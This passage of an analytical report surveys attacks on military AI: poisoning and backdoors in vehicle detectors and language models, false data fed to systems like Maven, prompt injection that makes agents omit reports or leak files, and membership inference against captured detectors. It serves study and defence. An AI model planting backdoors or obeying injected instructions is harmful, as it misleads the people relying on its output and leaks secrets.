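In war, clean-label poisoning might not require an accomplice, because armies train their detectors on pictures of the enemy's vehicles. The enemy could paint orange squares on its lorries and let the army photograph them for a year. Labellers would correctly mark them as lorries, and the detector might learn to associate the square with that label. The enemy would then paint the same square on its launchers, hoping the detector would classify them as lorries too. This is speculative, since the detector might still recognise launchers by their shape.

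Even specialists sometimes confuse backdoors with evasion. Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, illustrates hidden poisoning with a well-known experiment in which stickers on a stop sign made a model read it as a speed limit sign. But that was an evasion attack. The researchers designed the stickers to fool a model that nobody had poisoned, so checking its training data for tampering would not have prevented the attack.

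### Why armed forces are exposed

Because good military images are scarce, developers often start with a pretrained model, which has already learned to recognise everyday objects from a large public dataset. They then fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller set of military images. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research institute that works on military detectors, write in *AutoDetect* (2025) that developing them without public datasets or pretrained models is extremely slow and sometimes impossible.

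An attacker can tamper with a public dataset without breaking into anything. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and whoever trains a model downloads the files from those addresses. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work in which the attacker buys some of the listed addresses and can then change what people download. Hershkovitz concludes that an enemy may be able to influence a classified model without entering a classified network.

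Publishing a pretrained model is a more direct way to plant a backdoor, because the publisher controls the training and can use the stronger method that Dunnett and colleagues tested. The attacker does not need to know which vehicles an army will later add, since the backdoor can make the model miss any object that carries the trigger.

Fine-tuning on clean images does not reliably remove a backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned their traffic-sign models on 50 or 100 clean images, and in most cases the trigger still made the models miss signs more than 40% of the time. But an army would probably use many more images and also teach the model new classes of object. It is less clear how well a backdoor survives such thorough retraining.

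The attacker also has to get the army to choose the poisoned model. Most developers start with one of a few popular models from well-known makers, which are harder to tamper with than an unknown upload. A popular model also has many users, any of whom might discover the backdoor, and the attacker's own forces may use it too.

There is little evidence that anyone has done this to an army. Hershkovitz describes four main cases, none of which involves a military system. They include a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse and a study of poisoned medical data. The case closest to a state operation is the Pravda network, a group of Russian-linked websites that has placed misleading material in several language editions of Wikipedia, where developers may collect it to train language models. As with gradient-based attacks, the lack of known military cases is only weak evidence that none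 exists.

### TNO's test on military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues tested how well a backdoor works in a military detector. They had no large public dataset, so they collected 1,456 images from public sources and labeled 2,438 objects in them as civilian cars, military trucks or military tanks.

For the attack, they adapted BadDet, an earlier method for planting backdoors in detectors. They put a small, colourful patch in the top left corner of some training images and changed the label of every object in those images to "military truck". If the attack worked, the trained detector would label cars and tanks as military trucks in any image with the patch. They fine-tuned two pretrained detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, on the poisoned data and tried nine patch sizes from 10 to 50 pixels wide.

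The table shows the range of results across patch sizes. Attack success is the share of attempts in which the detector gave the false label to an image with the patch. The F1 score measures accuracy on clean images, where 100 means no missed objects and no false reports.

| Detector | Training images poisoned | Attack success | F1 score on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | – | 94.2 |
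| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3–28.9% | 77.4–86.0 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0–52.2% | 62.0–75.1 |
| YOLOv10 | None | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9–92.2 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9–86.1 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 64.6–76.7 |

The best result for the attacker, 52.2%, came from poisoning 40% of the images with the largest patch. But the detector's F1 score on clean images fell from 94.2 to 71.5, and Liezenga and colleagues think the developers would probably notice. Developers who have never trained a clean version, though, may blame a score of 71.5 on difficult images. They would be more likely to notice the patches, since a random sample of 20 images from a dataset with 20% poisoned has a 99% chance of including at least one patched image.

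Even the modest success rates may overstate how well the backdoor worked. The detectors also labelled many objects in clean images as trucks, often at a rate similar to or higher than that in images with the patch. With so many false labels in the training data, a detector may learn to label too many objects as trucks. If it mislabels 40% of images without the patch and 45% of images with it, an attacker could report a success rate of 45%, even though the patch accounts for only five percentage points.

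The results at different patch sizes fit this explanation. When 40% of the images were poisoned, the version of each detector that scored best on clean images also had the lowest attack success. For YOLOv10 at the two lower poisoning rates, the version with the highest attack success scored worst on clean images. The 52.2% result is an exception, since that detector scored better on clean images than most others at the same poisoning rate. To separate the two effects, researchers could train another detector with the same false labels but no patches.

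The attack's success did not rise or fall consistently with patch size, so an attacker would have to find a good size by trial and error, which is difficult without access to the army's model training. The dataset is also limited because most of its pictures show large vehicles from the ground, whereas drone images show small ones from above, and because the researchers added the patches digitally.

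### Finding the poisoned images

Liezenga and colleagues also built AutoDetect, a method for finding poisoned images before training. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. They trained theirs on ordinary COCO photographs, so it rebuilds similar scenes well but makes larger errors on a strange patch.

AutoDetect averages the error within each 25-by-25-pixel square of an image and keeps the highest average. It flags the image if this figure is unusually high compared with the errors on a set of images known to be clean. For the military dataset, this clean set had 99 images, few enough for a person to check by hand.

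The researchers tested AutoDetect on a clean and a poisoned copy of each test image. On the military images, it achieved an AUROC of 0.941, meaning that a randomly chosen poisoned image has about a 94% chance of getting a higher error than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5. An older method, PAD, scored 0.902 on the same images but did much worse on two larger civilian datasets, where AutoDetect scored 0.965 and 0.970.

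Poisoned images would probably make up a far smaller share of an army's data than the half used in this test. Suppose 250 of 100,000 images are poisoned, and AutoDetect misclassifies 5% of the poisoned images and 5% of the clean ones. It would flag about 238 poisoned images and nearly 5,000 clean ones. This would still be useful, because the army could check about 5,200 images by hand instead of 100,000.

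AutoDetect is much weaker against small patches. On COCO, it scored 0.503 for patches 10 pixels wide and 0.527 for patches 15 pixels wide, hardly better than guessing. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches can do much harm, but in their own attack tests with 30% of the images poisoned, YOLOv10 performed worst with the 10-pixel patch and YOLOv3 with the 15-pixel patch. These results are a reason not to dismiss small patches, though false labels may explain part of them.

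The method also relies on the trigger looking strange. AutoDetect was worse at detecting a picture of a banana than a checkerboard, and it might miss an orange square painted on a real roof. It cannot help if an army downloads a pretrained model without the images used to train it.

### A few hundred documents

Experiments on language models suggest that a backdoor can require far less poisoned data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. A model with a working backdoor would write normally until it saw the trigger, and then produce gibberish.

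They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model but only 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share. The same was true when the researchers poisoned the data used to fine-tune an existing model, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

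But it is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, describes the backdoors as simple ones that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to do something complex, such as steal data.

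Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models to operate a computer by typing commands and planted a more dangerous backdoor, which made them fetch and run a program from the attacker's server. The poison made up 0.1% of the training text, or roughly 500,000 documents, and the backdoor survived several later rounds of clean training. With 32 attempts at each task, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once on 92.7% of tasks. It never did so in ordinary tests without the trigger, and its general ability was the same as a clean model's.

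In that version, the trigger was a folder name containing the word "anthropic". The user's own request would supply the trigger, so the attacker would not need to send it to the finished model. A military equivalent might be the name of a unit or weapon, which an army's own staff would type.

With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, success fell to 10.5%. When Hu and colleagues also cut the poison to 2,500 documents, success fell to 1.4%, though they tested this in only one training run. Those 2,500 documents are ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, and the backdoor was much weaker, so harder behaviours seem to take more poison. Each behaviour may also require a minimum amount. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) poisoned the fine-tuning of models that use software tools, and found that 40 poisoned examples had no effect. With 80, the attack worked about 1% of the time, and success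 rose quickly as more were added.

The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues simulated doing this through comments on public web pages. About 3.4% of pages had comments, the software that extracts text from web pages kept 72% of them, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the developers' filters. Multiplying these gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Automated posting makes this feasible. However, some developers have a language model rewrite their training text, and Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of false claims.

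They also trained models on comments that favoured one company over another. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias and the larger ones kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models more likely to issue the attacker's command. The two studies planted very different behaviours in models far smaller than the leading ones, so it is hard to predict how much of a planted behaviour would remain in a model an army might buy.

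### Why the two results need not conflict

TNO's poisoned share, 20–40%, was much higher than Souly and colleagues' 0.00016%, mainly because TNO's dataset was small. It had 1,456 images, so 20–40% is at most about 290 to 580 images, which is close to the number of documents that Souly and colleagues used.

The share still matters because it affects how much the poison damages normal performance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this damage in language models and found that it roughly followed a power law:

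Δ ≈ C · ε^a

Here Δ is the relative increase in the model's perplexity (how badly it predicts clean text), ε is the share of poisoned data, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. If a is 1, a hundredth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. Halder and colleagues did not study backdoors, but their result helps explain why 250 documents can go unnoticed among billions of words. If detectors follow a similar rule, 500 poisoned images would do obvious damage in a dataset of 1,456 (34%) but hardly any in a dataset of a million (0.05%).

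TNO's backdoor was also harder for a detector to learn, because a patch in the corner of the picture had to change the labels of vehicles elsewhere in it, and a detector usually judges a vehicle mostly by the pixels on and around it. Dunnett and colleagues put the trigger on the object itself, as the launcher's owner would. They trained YOLOv5 on a poisoned traffic-sign dataset with only about 2,500 training images, and the detector gave the false label to 97% of signs with the trigger. On photographs of real signs, the false label appeared 82% of the time. TNO's figures may therefore understate what a well-placed trigger can do.

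None of this proves that a few hundred images would be enough to plant a backdoor in a detector trained on millions. With 30% of the images poisoned, the original BadDet attack succeeded 75.7% of the time on a dataset of about 10,000 images but only 48.5% of the time on COCO, which has about 328,000. The attack did worse on COCO despite using far more poisoned images, though COCO also has many more kinds of object. A direct test would keep the number of poisoned images at 300 while increasing the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. For military vehicles, this would first require a dataset of that size, which Liezenga and colleagues also call for.

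Until then, an army has more reason to worry about the large public datasets and pretrained models it starts from than about its own small collection of images. It can check a few thousand pictures by hand, and heavy poisoning would probably lower the detector's test scores, but it cannot read all the text used to train a commercial language model. Poisoning such a model is slow and uncertain, though, and an enemy who wants to mislead a decision-support system may find it easier to plant false reports in the sources the finished model draws on.

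## False data and hidden instructions in decision-support systems

A decision-support system may produce a map, a summary or a ranked list of targets. An enemy can distort this output with an evasion attack, by planting something false in the material the system reads.

### From the sensor to the commander's screen

The Maven Smart System is the best-documented decision-support system. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has since grown significantly. The platform can combine data such as drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents.

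Object detectors mark possible targets in live drone and satellite video with yellow boxes on the user's screen. The software shows these detections on a single map with data from other sources and the positions of friendly forces and civilians. When the user selects a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, and the user can compare their distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Language models answer questions about the data, look for patterns across thousands of detections and analyse documents that users upload.

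Suppose the army in the invented case has a system like this, and the owner of the missile launchers wants that army to waste missiles on an empty farm. The owner parks a plywood launcher beside the barn. Two soldiers talk on an open radio channel about taking fuel to the farm, and somebody posts an angry message online about military lorries blocking the village road. The army's system now holds items from three kinds of source that all point to the farm, so the farm moves up the list. Every model may have worked correctly. The detector found something shaped like a launcher, the speech software transcribed the radio call accurately, and the language model summarised the post fairly.

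| Where data enters | What an enemy could insert | What the enemy needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and infrared sensors | Decoys, patterns, false radar echoes | Control of its own vehicles and ground |
| Intercepted messages | Staged conversations, false positions | A radio and a script |
| News, social media and commercial data | Fake posts, articles or ship positions | An internet connection |
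| Captured documents and devices | False orders, instructions aimed at a language model | Something the army will pick up and read |
| Databases of known sites and units | Altered entries | A break-in or an accomplice |

Only the last row usually requires hacking, and even there an enemy can sometimes just wait, because a correct entry becomes false once the launcher moves.

A false item can also look more certain as it moves through the system. The detector may have reported "launcher, 62%", but a summary written two steps later may omit the percentage and state that there is a launcher at the farm. CSIS describes a Palantir example from March 2026 in which detections from an outside AI system flowed into Maven, where language-model assistants could query and analyse them. In such an arrangement, an enemy who fools the detector also misleads the language model.

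### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026. CSIS reports that the US military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before the system existed. The total later reached 13,000. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) dates that figure to one month into the war, while Vision of Humanity, citing Central Command, dates it to April 9, nearly six weeks in. Either date fits the 300 to 500 targets a day that Al-Monitor (2026) reported for the period after the first three weeks.

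Maven's part in this is less clear. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Its language functions ran on Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder, citing a Washington Post report, adds that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. But the Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how well it had performed. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their programmers intended, which is not a measured error rate.

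The number of targets struck shows how fast the campaign moved, but not how many of those targets the system had identified correctly. It is also not publicly known whether Iran tried to feed Maven false data.

Much less is public about other countries' systems. Bresnick and Probasco link to reports on a Russian system meant to improve decisions at the front, a Chinese one for planning and coordinating mass air strikes, and Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, adds Ukraine and the UK to the countries where AI has become integral to modernising targeting.

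### Corrupting data as a military strategy

Bresnick and Probasco argued in November 2026 that the rise of AI analysis based on large amounts of data makes corrupting data a possible military strategy. They added that this could profoundly affect civilian uses of data.

Armies have always planted false information, and a plywood launcher or a staged radio call would have worked in 1944. But before AI, most of what an army collected had no effect because nobody looked at it. In 2022, an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. A decoy in one of those images, or a fake post among millions of real ones, was probably wasted effort. Software that processes everything makes it more worthwhile to spread cheap falsehoods widely.

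A false entry may also spread further than before. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. With separate systems, a false entry in one might have stayed there. On a shared platform with more than 100,000 users, a planner, an intelligence analyst and a commander could all see the same false launcher.

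This strategy would harm civilians because armies increasingly rely on the same data as everyone else. If a navy watches public ship-tracking data, its enemy has a reason to falsify the ship positions that merchant crews use to avoid collisions. If targeting staff take the locations of hospitals from a public map, an enemy might mark an ammunition depot as a hospital. Once the staff discovered that, they might stop trusting the map's markings of real hospitals.

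Weaker states can start the same contest. Bresnick and Probasco mention that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases. That would give the United States a motive to put false information about its bases on the open web, where journalists and local residents would read it too.

The law on attacking data is unsettled. An army may lawfully attack only military objectives, meaning things that contribute to military action and whose loss would give the attacker a definite advantage. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Data as a Military Objective* argues that data can meet this test, and gives a digital weapons log as a clear example. It treats "dual use" data, such as a commercial database that an enemy uses to locate soldiers and their families, as a harder case. By that reasoning, a civilian database that feeds a targeting system could become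 a lawful target while ordinary customers still depend on it.

So far, the best-documented wartime attacks on civilian data have been physical. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes Iranian strikes on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, which disrupted banking and consumer services. On March 11, a strike hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary records for Iran's army and Revolutionary Guard, and interrupted their pay. These attacks support the claim that data has become a target, but they are weak evidence for data corruption as a strategy. A bank knows when a strike has destroyed its data and can turn to its backups, but it may copy quietly altered records into those backups for months.

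In Tucker (2026), *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, military officials warn that the information environment is already much less transparent than in the past and that AI will make it worse. This is a forecast, and it concerns the deception of people as much as of software.

### Why language models mix up instructions and material

The fake post about lorries would mislead a human reader as well as a machine. Prompt injection instead targets the language model, with text that a person would often find strange.

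An ordinary database program can keep commands and data apart. The programmer writes the command in advance, and whatever a user types goes into a separate slot that the program treats only as data. A language model receives both in a single input. The surrounding software joins the developer's rules, the user's question and any retrieved documents into one sequence of word fragments, and the model calculates a likely continuation from all of it. Markers show where each part begins, but they are part of the same sequence, and they affect the answer only as far as the model has learned in training to use them.

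Developers train models on examples in which the right answer follows the user's request and ignores commands inside a document. This makes a model more likely to ignore such commands, much as training on labelled pictures makes a detector more likely to recognise launchers, but it does not guarantee that the model will ignore them in text that differs from the examples.

Legitimate documents make the training harder because they are full of instructions. A captured order may contain instructions for a battalion to move at dawn, and a repair manual may include a step for disconnecting the battery. Users sometimes want the model to carry out the steps in a document, so it can't ignore every instruction it reads. It has to distinguish the instructions its user wants it to follow from those that are only part of the text.

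Suppose the army captures a laptop from the launchers' owner. An analyst uploads its 400 documents and asks the model where the launchers get their fuel. If one document contains text that causes the model to leave out a certain depot, the analyst receives a fluent summary that is correct about every other depot. Maven's Threads tool could be exposed to this, because Palantir's documentation, as quoted by CSIS, describes it as software for "ad hoc analyses with user-uploaded documents".

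The danger grows when the model is an agent, meaning that it can use tools such as file search and email as well as write text. An agent that follows a planted instruction could find a secret file and copy its contents into a message that reaches the enemy. This theft is possible only if the agent reads the enemy's text, can open the secret file and has some way to send data out, so removing any one of these conditions prevents it. Because the secret comes from files the agent can open, the theft works even if the model learned nothing secret in training.

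### How often prompt injection works

Researchers have measured prompt injection mainly in agents that do office work and programming. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts. An attempt counted only if the agent carried out a harmful action and met conditions for hiding it. *INFUSE* (2026) ran attacks on agents without added defences. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes legal tasks, and *LivePI* (2026) compares the routes by which injected text reaches the agent.

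| Evaluation | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
| *INFUSE* | 19.6% on average, as judged by a language model; 15.4% by a simpler automatic check |
| *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, legal tasks | 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 66.2% for GPT-5.2 |
| *LivePI*, text in emails | 2% to 20%, depending on the model |

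The rates differ so much partly because the tests measure different things. The competition's concealment rule lowered its rates by excluding attacks that a user would have noticed. But its participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which an enemy attacking a military system normally could not see.

Whether planted text works also depends on how it reaches the model. In *LivePI*, text planted in a group chat worked against every model tested, though the same models resisted most of the attacks sent by email. The paper attributes this at least partly to how the agent handled chat content. An army could therefore buy a resistant model and still lose much of the benefit because of the software around it.

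Some of the legal tasks resemble intelligence work. In one type of attack, the planted text made the agent send confidential messages to the wrong recipient up to 88.2% of the time with the most vulnerable model. In another, it made the agent leave out a judge's documented conflict of interest up to 87.5% of the time. A military agent with the same weakness might send a target list to the wrong recipient, or omit a report that civilians had moved into a building. Attacks that needed subtly biased wording succeeded less often.

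Even a low success rate may be enough for a patient enemy. If each planted document has a 0.5% chance of working and the attempts are independent, 100 documents give a 39% chance of at least one success. At 8.5%, at least one success is almost certain. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that ignores one document will probably ignore others like it. Planting 100 strange documents also gives the defender 100 chances to notice. But the competition also found that attacks which beat the most resistant models transferred widely, working 44–81% of the time. An enemy could develop an attack on a public model and try it on a military one.

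A more capable model is not necessarily more resistant to injection. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 but only 8.4% of the time against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. In the competition, a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability. This is a problem for armies, which cannot choose freely among models. CSIS explains that few were available on classified networks, and a senior Pentagon official admitted to having been "single-threaded on one vendor". After a contract dispute in 2026, the Pentagon labelled that vendor, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk and required its contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. The dispute was not about resistance to injection, and a replacement model could be more or less resistant than Claude.

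Most of these figures are for models that their makers have since replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that by July the company's latest models had saturated the common robustness tests, which could no longer show much improvement, so OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find harder cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as similar to or better than its predecessor on every prompt injection test reported, but more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Attacks still work. PromptArmor, a security company with an interest in showing that they do, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only one known to have broken through Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

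An attacker trained against one model may also make other models look safer than they are. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent tasks with planted text. The report warns against using the results to compare models, because Gray Swan had trained its automated attacker against Claude.

None of these evaluations tested a military system. The results for Claude come closest to testing Maven, but they leave out Palantir's software, the permissions Maven gives its assistants, and the people who check the answers. The results make it likely that such systems are somewhat vulnerable to prompt injection, but give little idea of how vulnerable.

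### What cross-checking can catch

Analysts rarely accept a single report, and the launchers' owner had to stage three to make the farm convincing. Comparing sources is a good defence as long as the sources are independent. Suppose 5% of farms in the area hide a launcher, and each kind of source is five times as likely to report one where it exists as where it does not. The analyst can combine the reports by multiplying the odds:

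odds of a launcher = (1 to 19) × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 to 19, or about 87%

But if all three reports come from one deception, together they should count for at most one report. The odds are then 5 to 19, a probability of about 21%. The analyst's mistake is counting the same evidence three times, which can also happen without an enemy, for example when two databases have copied the same social media post.

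Cross-checking still makes deception harder. For the plywood launcher to pass a closer look, its owner may have to heat it, make tyre tracks and send lorries to the farm every night. In the Chinese exercise at Zhurihe, the winning side did something like this with its "professional stand-ins". The best check is a source that the enemy does not control and may not know about, such as an informant in the village.

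Checking for prompt injection is different because the analyst has to open the original documents. Doing so will probably reveal an invented depot in a summary, but a missing depot is much harder to find because the analyst can't tell from the summary which of the 400 documents to open.

All this takes time, which AI could free up. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that staff once spent about 97% of their time assembling data and only 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven needed roughly 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. An army could use the saved labour to check each target more carefully, but Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that armies mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. The Washington Institute's *AI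 Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* stresses that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. This is harder if they are used to the machine being right.

### What a classified network keeps out

Maven runs on classified networks that an outsider cannot reach through a website, so the enemy cannot refine planted text by trial and error. An agent on a closed network also cannot send a stolen file to an ordinary internet address. These are large advantages over a commercial assistant that reads email and browses the web.

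However, an intelligence system is meant to collect material from the enemy. Staff carry captured documents across the air gap, and sensors pick up decoys and staged radio calls every day. Scanning a file for malicious code may miss a prompt injection, because the harmful part is ordinary language and may contain no code.

Data also leaves these networks by design. NATO allies use Maven, and Palantir's documentation, as CSIS quotes it, describes a feature for "auto-disseminating releasable products to partner networks", with a library of disclosure policies that runs on a language model. CSIS does not report that the model decides what to release. If an army let an AI agent decide, a planted instruction could make it send secrets to an ally that should not have them, and an enemy with access to the ally's network could read them.

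## How models leak targeting data and equipment details

An attacker can use prompt injection to steal secrets from files that an AI agent can open. A model with no access to files can also leak secrets, because its weights retain traces of the images or text it was trained on. An enemy who has a copy of the model, or can query it, may be able to recover the training data from those traces.

### What a captured detector shows directly

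An adversary can get some of the most useful information without any mathematics. Suppose one of the border army's drones crashes with an unencrypted detector on board, and the detector's list of object names includes three launcher variants. The army can presumably tell the three apart. If one is a new variant that has never left its depot, somebody probably photographed it there.

The files also show what kind of sensor the detector works with. A model for ordinary cameras takes three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, while a model for infrared cameras usually takes one.

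The owner's engineers can then run the detector on pictures of a launcher from every direction and several heights. If the "launcher" score is above 0.8 from steep angles but below 0.4 from near the horizon, the army probably trained it on overhead pictures, and a low-flying drone that looks sideways is less of a threat. The engineers can repeat the test with snow on the roof, a net over the cab or, for an infrared model, a cold engine. This gives them a list of conditions in which it is safer to move the launcher, which they can use even if they don't know why the detector fails in those conditions.

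### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a picture was in a model's training set. It works because a model tends to make more confident predictions on its training images than on new images. In the simplest version, which Vassilev and colleagues credit to Yeom and colleagues, the attacker compares a picture's loss with the average loss on the training images. If that average is 0.10, a picture whose correct label gets a probability of 0.97 has a loss of 0.03, so the attacker counts it as a training image. A picture whose correct label gets a probability of 0.62 has a loss of 0.48, so the attacker counts it as new.

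This goes wrong with easy pictures, which can have a low loss even if the model never trained on them. A more careful attacker trains shadow models to do the same job as the target model. The attacker trains some with the picture and others without it, then checks which group's answers the target's answer resembles. This requires many similar pictures and a lot of computing power. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* that the leading attacks train hundreds of shadow models. Their method trains a few models to imitate the target closely, and gets better results with less than 5% of the computation.

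Park and Kang (2020), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Object Detection Models*, made the first such attack on object detectors. They noticed that a detector's candidate boxes for an object agree more closely on training images than on new ones. They drew the boxes on a blank canvas, with higher-scoring boxes brighter, and trained an image classifier to tell from the canvas whether the original image was in the training data. The best version was right about 71% of the time for one type of detector and 67% for another, compared with 50% for random guessing.

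The attacker could see candidate boxes with scores as low as 0.01, before the software had discarded any duplicates. An analyst's screen that shows only boxes above 0.6 would not reveal enough for this attack, but engineers who control a captured drone's computer might be able to change those settings.

An accuracy of 71% is also poor for judging single pictures. Suppose the launchers' owner tests 1,000 photographs from a depot, and the army trained its model on ten of them. If the attack is equally accurate for both kinds of picture, it flags about seven of the ten, but it also wrongly flags about 287 of the other 990. Only about one flagged picture in 40 came from the training set, so a flag would not justify arresting the photographer.

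Testing a whole set works much better. If the army trained on all 200 pictures from one depot camera, the attack should flag about 142 of them, compared with about 58 if it trained on none. Pictures from one camera resemble each other, so the actual counts could differ more from these averages than they would for unrelated pictures. As a control, the owner can use pictures the same camera took after the drone crashed, which cannot have been used in training. If the attack flags far more of the old pictures than the new ones, the army probably has access to that camera or its recordings.

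*The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference* (2023) addresses this kind of question with a YOLO-family detector trained on 2,000 photographs of people. The study timed the detector's answers to those photographs and to 2,000 others. Because the attack relies on response times, hiding the detector's scores may not prevent it.

Access to the model's weights helps an attacker further. *LeakBoost* (Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier's internal calculations to turn each candidate picture into an "interrogation image", which exaggerates the difference between training images and new ones. These images made existing attacks substantially better at identifying training images with few false alarms, which is what the depot's owner would need.

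Protecting a detector against evasion can make this leak worse. In adversarial training, developers train a model on altered images so it learns to resist them. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that such models are particularly vulnerable to membership inference, and that the leak grows as they become more resistant. An army that hardens its detector against painted patterns may therefore expose more about its sources if a drone carrying it crashes.

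### Reconstructing images and inferring properties

Membership inference requires the attacker to have the picture already. In model inversion, the attacker tries to create one. An evasion attack changes a picture to raise the loss, but here the program starts from a blank or random image and changes it to lower the loss for the label "launcher":

reconstructed image = the x that minimises L(f(x), y) + λ · R(x)

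f is the model, y is the label and L is the loss. R is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the search can end in meaningless patterns that happen to score well. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) explains that when attackers learn this penalty from other images, the result depends on how closely those images match the private ones.

Vassilev and colleagues point out that inversion produces something similar to the training images, not an actual training image. The launchers' owner would learn little from a blurry picture of equipment it already has. The attack is more worrying when each label stands for one person. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) describes an attack on a face recognition model that reconstructed images of all 40 people the model could recognise. The researchers first copied the model and then inverted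 the copy, which took about a twentieth of the queries needed to invert the original directly. If an army used a similar model at checkpoints, an enemy who captured one of the devices might learn whose faces the army was looking for.

Recovering an exact training image is harder. Vassilev and colleagues cite one attack that assumes the attacker already has every other image in the training set, and another that works from the weights of a simple two-label classifier. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) found that recovery from the weights depended strongly on knowing the range of values the training images could take. Shifting all the images' values by a secret amount before training largely protected them. An enemy would normally know the range because digital images use a standard one, so the finding offers little reassurance without a precaution such as the secret shift.

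An attacker can use property inference to estimate, for example, the share of training images that show snow. The attacker trains one group of models on data with, say, 5% snow and another on data with 40%, then trains a classifier to tell the groups apart by their weights or outputs. Running the classifier on the captured detector gives an estimate of which group the detector resembles. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker who can also poison the detector's training data gets a more accurate estimate.

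For a military detector, the property might be the share of training pictures that are infrared, were taken from a steep angle or show a new launcher variant. But an enemy who has the detector can learn whether it works in snow by running 100 snowy pictures through it. That is easier than inferring how many training pictures show snow, and it answers the more urgent question. Property inference is useful when the enemy wants to know how the army collects its images. For example, if most of the training pictures have shadows of about the same length and direction, they may come from a satellite that passes at the same time each day.

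### Text that a language model repeats

A language model trains by predicting the next fragment of text, and it can sometimes reproduce passages from its training text word for word. Researchers first demonstrated this by planting artificial secrets, called canaries, in the training text and extracting them from the trained model. They later extracted real text, including email addresses, phone numbers and locations. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers can extract more when they already know more. In one case, researchers gave a model one sentence from a New York Times article and recovered more of the article by adding each new piece of output to the next prompt.

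Suppose a force fine-tunes a language model on its own classified orders, and an attacker knows that one order begins "3rd Battery will occupy firing positions at grid". The attacker types this and lets the model continue. If the model memorised the order, the next six digits may be the battery's real position, but the model will probably produce six plausible digits even if it didn't memorise the order.

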